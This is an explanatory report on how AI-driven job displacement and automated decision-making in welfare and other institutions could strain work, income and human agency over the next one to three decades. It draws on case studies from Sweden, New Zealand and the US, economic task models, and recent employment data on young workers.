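# AI, job loss and delegated decisions: how institutions could be strained over the next one to three decades

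## What do "medium term", "displacement" and "loss of agency" mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human judgement or training, such as reading a case file, answering a query or predicting who will repay a loan. Its spread could strain institutions in two ways over the coming decades. Employers may use AI for work they now pay people to do, and organisations may let AI systems make decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Some observers expect governments, schools and courts to adapt, as they did to earlier machines. Others fear that people could permanently lose control of the economy and the state. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because writers use words such as "displacement" and "control" to mean different things.

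### A benefits office in Sweden

In 2017 Trelleborg, a city of 40,000 in southern Sweden, became the country's first municipality to let software decide applications for financial aid on its own. *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation*, from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, describes the procedure. First-time applicants met a caseworker. After that they had to reapply every month, and online reapplications went to a program the city called Ernst. Ernst compared the month's income and expenses with the previous month's, pulled tax, income and student-loan records from a shared government database, and approved or rejected the application. If the person's circumstances had changed much, it passed the file to a caseworker instead. By 2020 Ernst was deciding about a third of reapplications, each in less than a minute, whereas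 a decision could previously take two days.

According to AlgorithmWatch, the main aim was to save time and move staff from handling documents to meeting applicants. The Eticas Foundation reports that the city cut its benefits caseworkers from 11 to 3. Both accounts can be true if the other eight moved to different posts.

Outsiders had trouble finding out how the program made decisions. Simon Vinge, chief economist of a Swedish union for professionals, asked the city in June 2018. After complaining to the parliamentary ombudsman, he got some screenshots and a flow chart. The journalist Freddi Ramel went to court for the source code and won, receiving 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. Vinge wrote that having the code changed nothing.

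Ernst was crude by 2026 standards because it followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. Even so, both pressures were present in one small office. The software took over work that caseworkers had done, and applicants who wanted to know why they were refused had fewer people to ask.

### Where the idea of a medium term came from

Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, sorted most writing about AI's effects on society into two clusters. The larger one dealt with systems already in use or close to it, and with problems such as biased algorithms, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. The other dealt with existential risk, the danger that AI far beyond human ability could destroy humanity or end its autonomy. Few people worked on the period in between. Parson and colleagues' explanation was that researchers can study the record of immediate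 harms, and can reason about a superintelligence by stipulating what it would be like, but can do neither for the middle period.

Parson and colleagues distinguish the middle range from the present by the scale, scope, complexity and integration of what AI does. Today's systems mostly contribute to decisions that someone already makes, such as a doctor's diagnosis. In the middle range, AI might do similar work in such volume that the original decision-makers lose power, or it might steer outcomes that no single person now decides, such as those of a market. Human control marks the far boundary, since AI in this range is "still to a substantial degree developed and deployed under human control". Parson and colleagues concede that the practical extent of that control may be ambiguous in any given application.

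Other researchers also objected to the two-way split. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected, because policies made for today's problems could shape what happens much later. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate spectrums: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how well people understand those effects, and how extreme they are. For institutions, the most useful step is to separate the first two, because unsophisticated software can have effects that last for decades.

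*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) lists six ways to separate the near, medium and long term: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, size of impact and urgency. These can classify the same technology differently. For example, the US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s, through the 2050s. If engineers fitted it with today's AI and left that AI in place, the technology would be near-term by feasibility but still in service a generation from now. Baum settled on a mixed definition in which near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI falls between the two.

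Baum then proposed the medium-term AI hypothesis, which holds that some intermediate period matters both to "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and to "futurists", who worry about radically more powerful systems. The hypothesis could be wrong if that period is too speculative for presentists and too tame for futurists. Baum examined it by argument, without surveying either camp, and found some support and some unclear cases. The argument is most persuasive for governance institutions, because they last. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War, and a body that governments set up for today's AI could still be in charge when much stronger systems arrive.

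Job loss shows how unstable these boundaries are. As Baum noted, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh classed "wide-scale loss of jobs" as a long-term issue. By 2025, CFG, a European think tank, was calling AI-driven labour disruption a plausible near-term scenario. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* likewise places the displacement of early-career and highly exposed workers in its near-term phase. AI had advanced quickly in between, and if it reaches human level in all areas within a few years, as some forecasters now expect, the medium term in Baum's sense is almost over. A boundary based on control is more stable, since very capable AI could still operate for decades under laws and managers that people can change.

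*Medium term* here means the next one to three decades, a period when AI is used widely enough to change how institutions work but people still largely control how it is developed and deployed. Prunkl and Whittlestone used the term for a shorter period, five to ten years. The longer span suits the institutions in question. A child who starts school in 2026 will leave it around 2039 and may not draw a pension until the 2080s. Courts work out new questions case by case, and a tax system that relies on wages needs years to shift to other sources of revenue. Government administration also changes slowly. In 2025 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's benefits, was partway through a ten-year replacement of 30-year-old computer systems, according to Oliver in *What's going on at the MSD?*. The Dutch government wants to cut 25,000 civil-service jobs, about 15%, with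 the help of AI, and expects to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026).

Legislatures can move faster than that. In 2025 New Zealand's parliament rushed through a law that made some claimants confirm their circumstances every year. Officials could not keep up with the paperwork and wrongly suspended people's payments, and the prime minister apologised (Crimp, 2026, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*). The Ministry of Social Development blamed a gap in the legislation and a backlog that arose because it had underestimated the work (*Findings of review into suspension of some payments*, 2026). Neither fault involved AI, but the episode suggests that carrying out a law takes longer than passing it.

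### Work and income

*Economic displacement* is the loss of paid work, or of its value, because AI does the work instead. Worcestershire County Council in England may soon be an example. It is cutting 22 social care roles, and an AI tool could help replace them, according to Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*. People can also be displaced while keeping their jobs, as when a translator keeps every client but earns half as much for correcting machine drafts.

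The word "because" in the definition excludes many cases. *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) reports that the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, cut more than 7,100 jobs, over 13% of its workforce, and expanded AI on its public phone lines. The government had chosen to shrink the agency, and AI took some of the calls. Those totals don't show how many of the jobs AI displaced, if any. Displacement also doesn't determine what happens to the worker afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment describes an "excited" camp that expects AI to create large numbers of new jobs and an "alarmed" one that fears AI will take over tasks end to end.

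The *labour share* is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. If a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it for work, the labour share is 60%. If AI then raises national income to 120 and total pay to 66, workers as a group earn more, but the labour share falls to 55%. The labour share can therefore fall while pay rises. It can also stay steady when workers are displaced, if they find equally well-paid work.

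*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. If form-checking and routine letters fill half of a caseworker's week and AI can handle both, the job is roughly 50% exposed. The office might then employ half as many caseworkers, or keep them all and clear its backlog. Exposure figures do not measure job loss, although they are often reported that way in headlines.

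### Decisions and agency

A *consequential decision* is one that seriously affects someone's life or rights, such as a decision about a job, a loan, medical care, liberty or the use of force. The term covers stopping a disability benefit but not recommending a film.

*Delegation* means letting an AI system make such a decision, or shape it so strongly that the person in charge rarely departs from the system's output. Ernst made decisions outright. Shaping is harder to spot. CT Mirror (2026) describes American caseworkers who are under pressure to clear the queue, and whose software has often organised a case by category, missing document and deadline before they reach the client. The caseworker still signs the decision, but whether it is really the caseworker's depends on how often he or she overrules the software, which an agency could measure.

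Official definitions tend to be narrower. According to Waatea News' *Welfare Warning*, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development calls a decision automated when a process makes it without substantial human involvement, and this includes some decisions to stop a benefit. A decision that software shaped but a person signed may not meet that definition. The ministry says automation makes repetitive work faster and more consistent. *Automated decision-making*, from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, adds that automation does not replace staff where a decision needs their discretion.

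The Ministry of Social Development (2025) has also insisted that its simple rules-based tools are not AI. This objection is fair, and it limits what we can infer from cases like Trelleborg. A rule-following program has to hand over whatever falls outside its rules, as Ernst did with about two in three reapplications. Newer AI can read a medical report and write reasons, so it can also decide cases that call for judgement. Experience with the older systems is good evidence of what happens to claimants when no person hears them, but we can't infer much from it about how well a more capable system would decide.

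*Human agency* is the practical ability of people, alone or through institutions, to make, contest and reverse decisions that affect them. For an individual, this means being able to get a particular refusal reviewed and corrected. The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* describes a case that did not involve AI. Tom Evison, an 84-year-old New Zealander, took his documents to a service centre on 21 July, then received a letter dated the same day saying his payments would stop because he had not met a deadline of 28 July. A right of appeal would help him only if someone reviewed his file while he still needed the money.

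Collective agency is the ability of voters, through parliaments, courts and the press, to change how the whole system works. In May 2026 New Zealand passed a law that lets the welfare ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified provisions, with safeguards. *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (1News, 2026) reports the ministry's assurance that the change would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* explains that Parliament debated the bill under urgency and so skipped the committee stage, when the public can comment. The law could be read as an exercise of collective agency, because elected representatives passed it and can repeal it, or as a loss of it, because the claimants it affects had no formal chance to speak first.

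People can have individual agency without collective agency, or the reverse. A claimant may win an appeal while the same error continues to affect other claimants, and voters may force a redesign years too late to help the person who complained. Sometimes officials cannot correct a system either. When the lawyer Kevin De Liban sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, he learned that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

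### How the two problems connect

A single AI system can both displace a worker and take over the worker's decisions, often removing the person who could hear an objection. At the US Social Security Administration, an AI phone bot was handling nearly 41% of calls by July 2025. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes one caller, a former employee of the agency, who asked how to prevent overpayments and got stock answers to other questions until the bot glitched and passed him to a human. Formal challenges also slowed. CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* counts over 73,000 more pending disability appeals in February 2026 than in January 2025. In Nextgov/FCW's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026), the agency says service has improved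 and credits "smarter technology" among other things. The agency's staff cuts would probably have lengthened the queues even without AI, so the bot's contribution is uncertain.

Employees also notice when a rule is going wrong. According to the Labour Party's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis*, 16,270 pensioners and veterans in New Zealand lost a winter heating payment, and ministry staff raised the alarm two days after payments began. Labour is in opposition and has an interest in blaming job cuts. Still, a program built to apply the faulty rule would have applied it, and someone outside the program would have had to notice the error.

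A less direct connection is through bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because the other side needs something from you. People who lose their income may also lose some of their bargaining power. Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, took up the Trelleborg model in 2018, and 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. They doubted that automated decisions were legal and feared that the reorganised service would miss problems such as risks to a child's welfare. As of early 2020 the town had not moved to full automation. AlgorithmWatch does not claim that the walkout was the reason, but the town could not ignore losing three quarters of its caseworkers. Once software does most of the work, the same protest disrupts the employer much less.

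The gradual disempowerment hypothesis extends this reasoning from one office to a whole country. The idea is that people lose influence step by step as economies, cultures and states stop needing them. An obvious objection is that people who lose their jobs can still vote, and a large bloc of angry voters can be powerful.

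## How does AI raise or lower the demand for human work?

Workers can bargain only while employers need them, so their bargaining power depends on whether AI reduces that need or shifts it to other work. Economists usually study this with a *task model*, which treats production as a set of tasks, each performed by people or machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out an influential version in 2018 and 2019, and most of the models below build on it.

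### Three effects on wages

To settle a claim, an insurer has to read the form, check the policy, value the damage and write to the customer. It gives each task to whichever person or machine does it most cheaply. If AI becomes cheaper than clerks at reading forms, the insurer needs fewer clerks for the same number of claims, an effect called *displacement*.

Processing claims more cheaply also has a *productivity effect*. The insurer can cut its premiums and sell more policies, which creates more work valuing damage and writing to customers. Even if it sells no more policies, its customers can spend what they save on premiums, which pays for other people's work. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines, such as investigating claims that customers have faked with AI-generated photographs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this *reinstatement*, because it brings people back into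 production.

Displacement lowers the demand for human work, while the productivity effect and reinstatement raise it. The net effect on the average wage follows from the labour share by simple arithmetic:

wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose, with invented numbers, that output per worker is 100 and people do 80% of the tasks. If every task earns an equal share of income, the labour share is also 80% and the average wage is 80. AI then takes over a fifth of people's tasks, leaving them with 64%. The wage stays at 80 only if output per worker rises to 125. If the AI is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces and output per worker reaches only 105, the wage falls to about 67. If output per worker reaches 140, the wage rises to about 90. Even with output per worker at 105, the wage returns almost to 80 if new tasks bring people's share back up to 76%.

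Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for wages than excellent AI, since both displace people but only excellent AI makes output much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so" automation (cited in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). The arithmetic gives only the average pay of people in work, which can rise while the number of people in work falls.

### Why earlier machines did not end work

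Farm machinery replaced most of the jobs in the economy, and workers as a whole prospered. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* explains this mainly through prices. When machines do a huge amount of work cheaply, their products become cheap too, so households spend little on them. Computers are everywhere, yet families spend many times more on housing, health care or restaurant meals, which still take a lot of human work, than on computers.

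Computing is a good test because its price fell so far. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year, although someone who had known in 1970 how powerful computers would become might well have expected most workers to become obsolete.

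Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much work machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks essential to an industry and estimate how far machines performed each one at different dates, a method they call heroic. By this estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, the labour share fell only from 65% to 58%. The contrast would remain even if the estimate were some way off. People kept a much larger share of income than of tasks, so the simplifying assumption of equal slices in the invented example makes automation look worse for workers than it has been.

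New tasks have recently become a less reliable source of work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement in the United States intensified over four decades and that new work did not always keep pace.

### What if AI also does the new tasks?

Reinstatement, in which new tasks create work for people, has depended on each machine doing only a few things, so that people could learn to do the rest. A combine harvester, for example, could not do the office jobs that farm workers' children moved into. AI that learns new work as readily as people do would remove this limit, because employers could give new tasks to AI from the start.

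*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) compares two formulas for economic output. In the industrial economy, output is Y = A × F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Firms could build more capital but not more people, so labour became the scarce input, and its average return rose about twentyfold. Korinek then supposes that firms have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work, and robots that match them at physical work. Output becomes Y = A × F(K, L + M), where M stands for these machines. L and M are added together because an extra machine does the same job as an extra worker. Labour is then no scarcer than machines, and firms can keep building machines.

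The conclusion follows from the assumption, so the assumption needs scrutiny. Progress in robotics matters as much as progress in software. If robots lag software by twenty years, people will keep the physical tasks for that long, though office workers who move into those jobs may push down pay.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a path to full automation in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a ceiling and automation reaches it. Wages can also fall well before that point if automation spreads faster than firms can build up the capital it needs, because displaced people crowd into the remaining tasks before output has grown enough to compensate. Over the next one to three decades, whether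 investment keeps up with automation may matter more than whether a ceiling exists.

### Why the tasks that AI cannot do may become more valuable

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Better work on the engines would not have made up for the seal. Economists use the accident to illustrate *weak links*, tasks whose failure or scarcity limits everything else. In the task model, such tasks are complements.

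The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an unlimited quantity of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti derive a striking formula from this. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of national income, and nothing else changed, output would multiply by

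(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all the thinking work that people could do from a remote computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, and would more than triple if it is 0.75. They choose 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. Most of these estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit for σ. Their choice of 0.3 is reasonable, but the estimates come from an economy in which machines never did most of the thinking.

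Weak links, the tasks that limit output, affect pay because scarce work is paid more. Suppose a surveyor spends one hour inspecting each house and three hours writing the report. If AI takes over the writing, the surveyor can inspect eight houses a day instead of two. If cheaper surveys attract four times as many customers, inspection is the scarce part and surveyors may earn more. If demand stays the same, the firm needs only a quarter of its surveyors. People are still needed for the bottleneck task, but the workers who do it are protected only if demand grows or they can move to other scarce work.

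Bottlenecks can also move. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may well take over those choices too, and the bottleneck would then be running the experiment or getting permission to run it.

Jones and Tonetti simulated three long-run possibilities. If AI can never do some small share of essential tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, because machines make everything else so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people who do those last tasks. If AI can do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. If people's share of tasks keeps shrinking forever but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at about 36%, close to its level since 1950.

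These futures are hard to tell apart in advance. When Jones and Tonetti based the simulation on the past record of US private business, economic growth was almost the same in all three for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 was only 13% above the old trend. When they assumed that machines throughout the economy would improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passed 6% a year by 2030. Income in the model then became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people, which suggests that something outside the model would have to change first. The assumption of faster improvement looks closer to recent AI, at least for office work. Korinek estimated in 2024 that the effective computing behind leading systems was growing about tenfold a year.

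### When computing can reproduce all essential work

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows why wages need not fall to zero even if AI eventually removes every weak link. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work*, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, is essential for growth. *Supplementary work*, perhaps hospitality or live performance, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

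Growth requires more and more bottleneck work, and the number of people is fixed, so computers end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, a worker is worth the computing power they save. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reproducing an hour of an accountant's work takes 10 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth £3. An employer will pay the accountant up to £30 an hour, because using a computer instead would mean losing £30 of other output. Supplementary work that stays with people pays less than this limit, since otherwise employers would automate it too.

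The limit does not rise as the economy grows. If the economy has 100 such workers and adds ever more computing power, hourly output and wages develop like this:

| Units of computing | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | £30,000 | £3,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | £300,000 | £3,000 | 1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but almost all the income goes to the owners of the computers. Cheaper computing does not necessarily reduce wages. If better software halved the computing needed for every kind of work, each unit of computing would produce twice as much and the accountant would still earn £30. The people at risk are those whose work becomes easy to reproduce faster than everyone else's. If only accounting needed half as much computing, the accountant's wage would fall to about £15.

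Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose that a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they could produce as people did before and earn their old wages. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add most, so total wages outside the zone must be at least as high. Some people can still lose badly, because the argument only covers total wages. The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. The zone would need land and energy too, and Restrepo accepts that the guarantee for wages fails if AI companies bid up the price of these.

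In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that the gains to workers are much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, but today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from here to full automation. The authors also note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Their most troubling point is that if owners of AI become rich enough to dominate politics, they may change the rules, and workers might no longer receive what their work is worth.

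How wages change during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects automation to spread gradually and total wages to rise, although workers in a given occupation may have bad years while AI takes over some of their tasks. If computing power is plentiful but automation requires better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay, because workers whose last hard task is automated lose the premium that their scarce skill had earned.

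Thompson and colleagues suspect that computing will stay expensive enough to slow automation. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate is for systems built for particular visual tasks, and a general model shared by many employers could cost each of them much less.

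### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas drop the assumption that firms will always have customers for what they produce. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality.

In a hypothetical example, ten firms of equal size pay each worker 100, and AI can do a worker's job for 60. A laid-off worker recovers 30 of the lost 100 through new work or benefits, so their income falls by 70. People spend 80% of their income on the ten firms' products, so each layoff cuts the firms' combined sales by 56. The firm that makes the layoff saves 40 and bears only a tenth of the lost sales, 5.6, so it gains 34.4. The other nine together lose 50.4 in sales. If every firm lays off one worker, each saves 40 but loses 56 in sales, which leaves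 it 16 worse off.

Every firm can foresee this and will still automate, because it gains 34.4 by doing so whatever the others do. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each firm would profit from breaking it. A firm with no competitors would bear the full 56, so it would keep the worker. More competition therefore makes the problem worse. AI that outproduces a person also makes it worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, and when all of them try, none gains any. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task.

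How bad the trap is depends on the assumed numbers. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of a wage, people spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. If the wage is 100, a layoff saves the firm 70 and costs the sector 35 in sales, so firms as a group gain from some automation. They still automate too much, because each further task is harder to hand to AI. With very many competitors, they automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profit, which eliminates the entire gain. If every task were equally easy to automate, full automation would maximise the firms' joint profit and there would be no trap.

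The effect depends mostly on three assumptions. One is that displaced workers do not recover their income. If they found equally good jobs, the effect would vanish, and if they found better ones, firms would automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite studies showing that people who lose their jobs suffer large, lasting falls in earnings. But those studies follow laid-off workers, and total spending also depends on the people other employers hire because goods have become cheaper.

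The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their gains on the sector's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the effect shrinks, but in their illustration it disappears only if owners spend at least half. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) offers some support for low spending. It roughly calculates that an extra dollar of AI profit, once built into share prices, adds about 1.6 cents to consumption, though this is spending out of wealth, which is normally much lower than spending out of a year's income. Owners can also invest what they don't consume. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats capital owners' savings as a source of finance for further investment, and building a data centre pays construction workers, who then spend their wages. Such investment can keep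 total spending up for years, even as it speeds up the next round of automation.

Prices are the third weak point. In the basic model, AI produces what the worker did, so after the layoffs firms sell the same quantity of goods at lower prices. Their revenue falls, but anyone whose income has held up can buy more. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI raise output, they concede that their measure understates what consumers gain. The model also has no central bank that cuts interest rates when spending falls. The externality is a sound reason to expect too much automation in a competitive industry, but a weaker reason to expect a whole economy to run out of customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

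### What each model would lead us to observe

New occupations are better evidence than layoffs of which model is right, because all the models allow for layoffs. If reinstatement still works, employment should grow in jobs that barely existed a few years earlier. If Korinek is right about where AI is heading, new kinds of work will keep appearing but with few vacancies for people.

The weak-link view and Restrepo's differ on how much income will go to computing. Jones and Tonetti found that information technology's share of US private-business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, even though computers did far more. If tasks remain strong complements, AI could follow the same course, and pay should rise for the work it cannot do. In Restrepo's view, computing's share rises towards 100%, and wages in automated occupations stop tracking national output and instead track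 the cost of the computing that could replace the workers. A few years of rising payments for computing would not show which view is right, because the share also rose during the dot-com boom before falling back.

The layoff trap should lower profits, whereas a technology that cuts costs ordinarily raises them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would therefore look for industries in which profits shrink as firms replace staff, and they suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. A recession also brings layoffs and lower profits, so the better test is to compare industries with many small competitors against those that a few firms dominate. The trap should do more damage where competition is stronger.

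## What has AI done to jobs so far?

By late 2026, economists had found no sign that AI had caused mass unemployment. They did find that fewer young people were working in the occupations most exposed to AI, but disagreed about how much of that decline AI had caused. Most of the evidence is American and covers the period since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

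*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of which tasks a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could help people do much faster.

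Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, which is slower but far from widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs these young workers held in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

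Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

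The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations in which users mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment of young workers fell where handing tasks over was common, by roughly 10% for each standard deviation increase in how common it was, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly worked alongside the AI, employment held steady or rose. This may be because new graduates bring textbook knowledge, which AI has also learned, while older workers have learned things on the job that nobody wrote down. That would fit the weak-link version of the task model, in which the work AI cannot do becomes more valuable.

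### How much of the gap did AI cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. One is that occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that hurt graduates after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. In a sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. The adjusted figures may be too low, though, because if AI is best at what universities teach, adjusting for education also removes some of AI's own effect.

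The timing is also hard to interpret because exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then declined. Since mid-2020, their position relative to the least exposed occupations has worsened by about 30 points for young workers. Of those, 13 points reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, when exposed jobs had already returned to their pre-pandemic position, so a simple return to normal does not explain them.

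Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared groups of workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a bad year for the whole firm. These estimates point in the same direction as the raw figures, but they are fragile. Their precision varies with the sample, and they changed more than the raw figures did when the team improved its data processing.

From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The 2-point gap is indistinguishable from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Some young people may also have found exposed jobs at small firms, which the ADP sample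 under-represents. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the national decline, though the direction is probably right.

Government employment records show a change in the same direction. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, used administrative data that link workers to employers and compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly through fewer hires, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. These records are not limited to one payroll company's customers. But industry is a less precise measure of exposure than occupation, since a bank employs security guards as well as analysts.

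Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing casts doubt on AI as the cause, because few employers could have reorganised work around a chatbot within months, although some may have held back on hiring in anticipation. Tucker also found that some trends had changed at the start of the pandemic, and estimated that surprises in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

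Remote work is the main rival explanation. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT. It also reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, however, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found the same pattern among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found a much larger role for remote work. Remote work may well explain some of the decline, but it is hard to see how it explains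 the decline in jobs that people cannot do from home.

### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

New graduates look for work in early summer, so a collapse in entry-level hiring should be most visible then. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to examine June, July and August 2026. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares summer 2026 with the previous four summers. It also compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

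Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment in 2026, and no significant rise relative to either comparison group. Official unemployment omits people who want a job but have not searched for one in the past four weeks. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether an occupation allows remote work.

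These findings are compatible with the payroll study because employment in an occupation can fall without unemployment rising. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. By June 2026 those 57 had fallen to about 51 and the other 43 had risen to about 47, so total employment for the age group had fallen by only 2%. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but now manages a restaurant, or has gone back to university, is not counted as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also counted all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, so any problem confined to programmers and customer-service staff would show up less clearly in their results.

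Three of the four earlier summers in their comparison came after ChatGPT's release, so the baseline would already include part of any effect that built up gradually. A survey with few respondents in any narrow group can also miss a modest rise.

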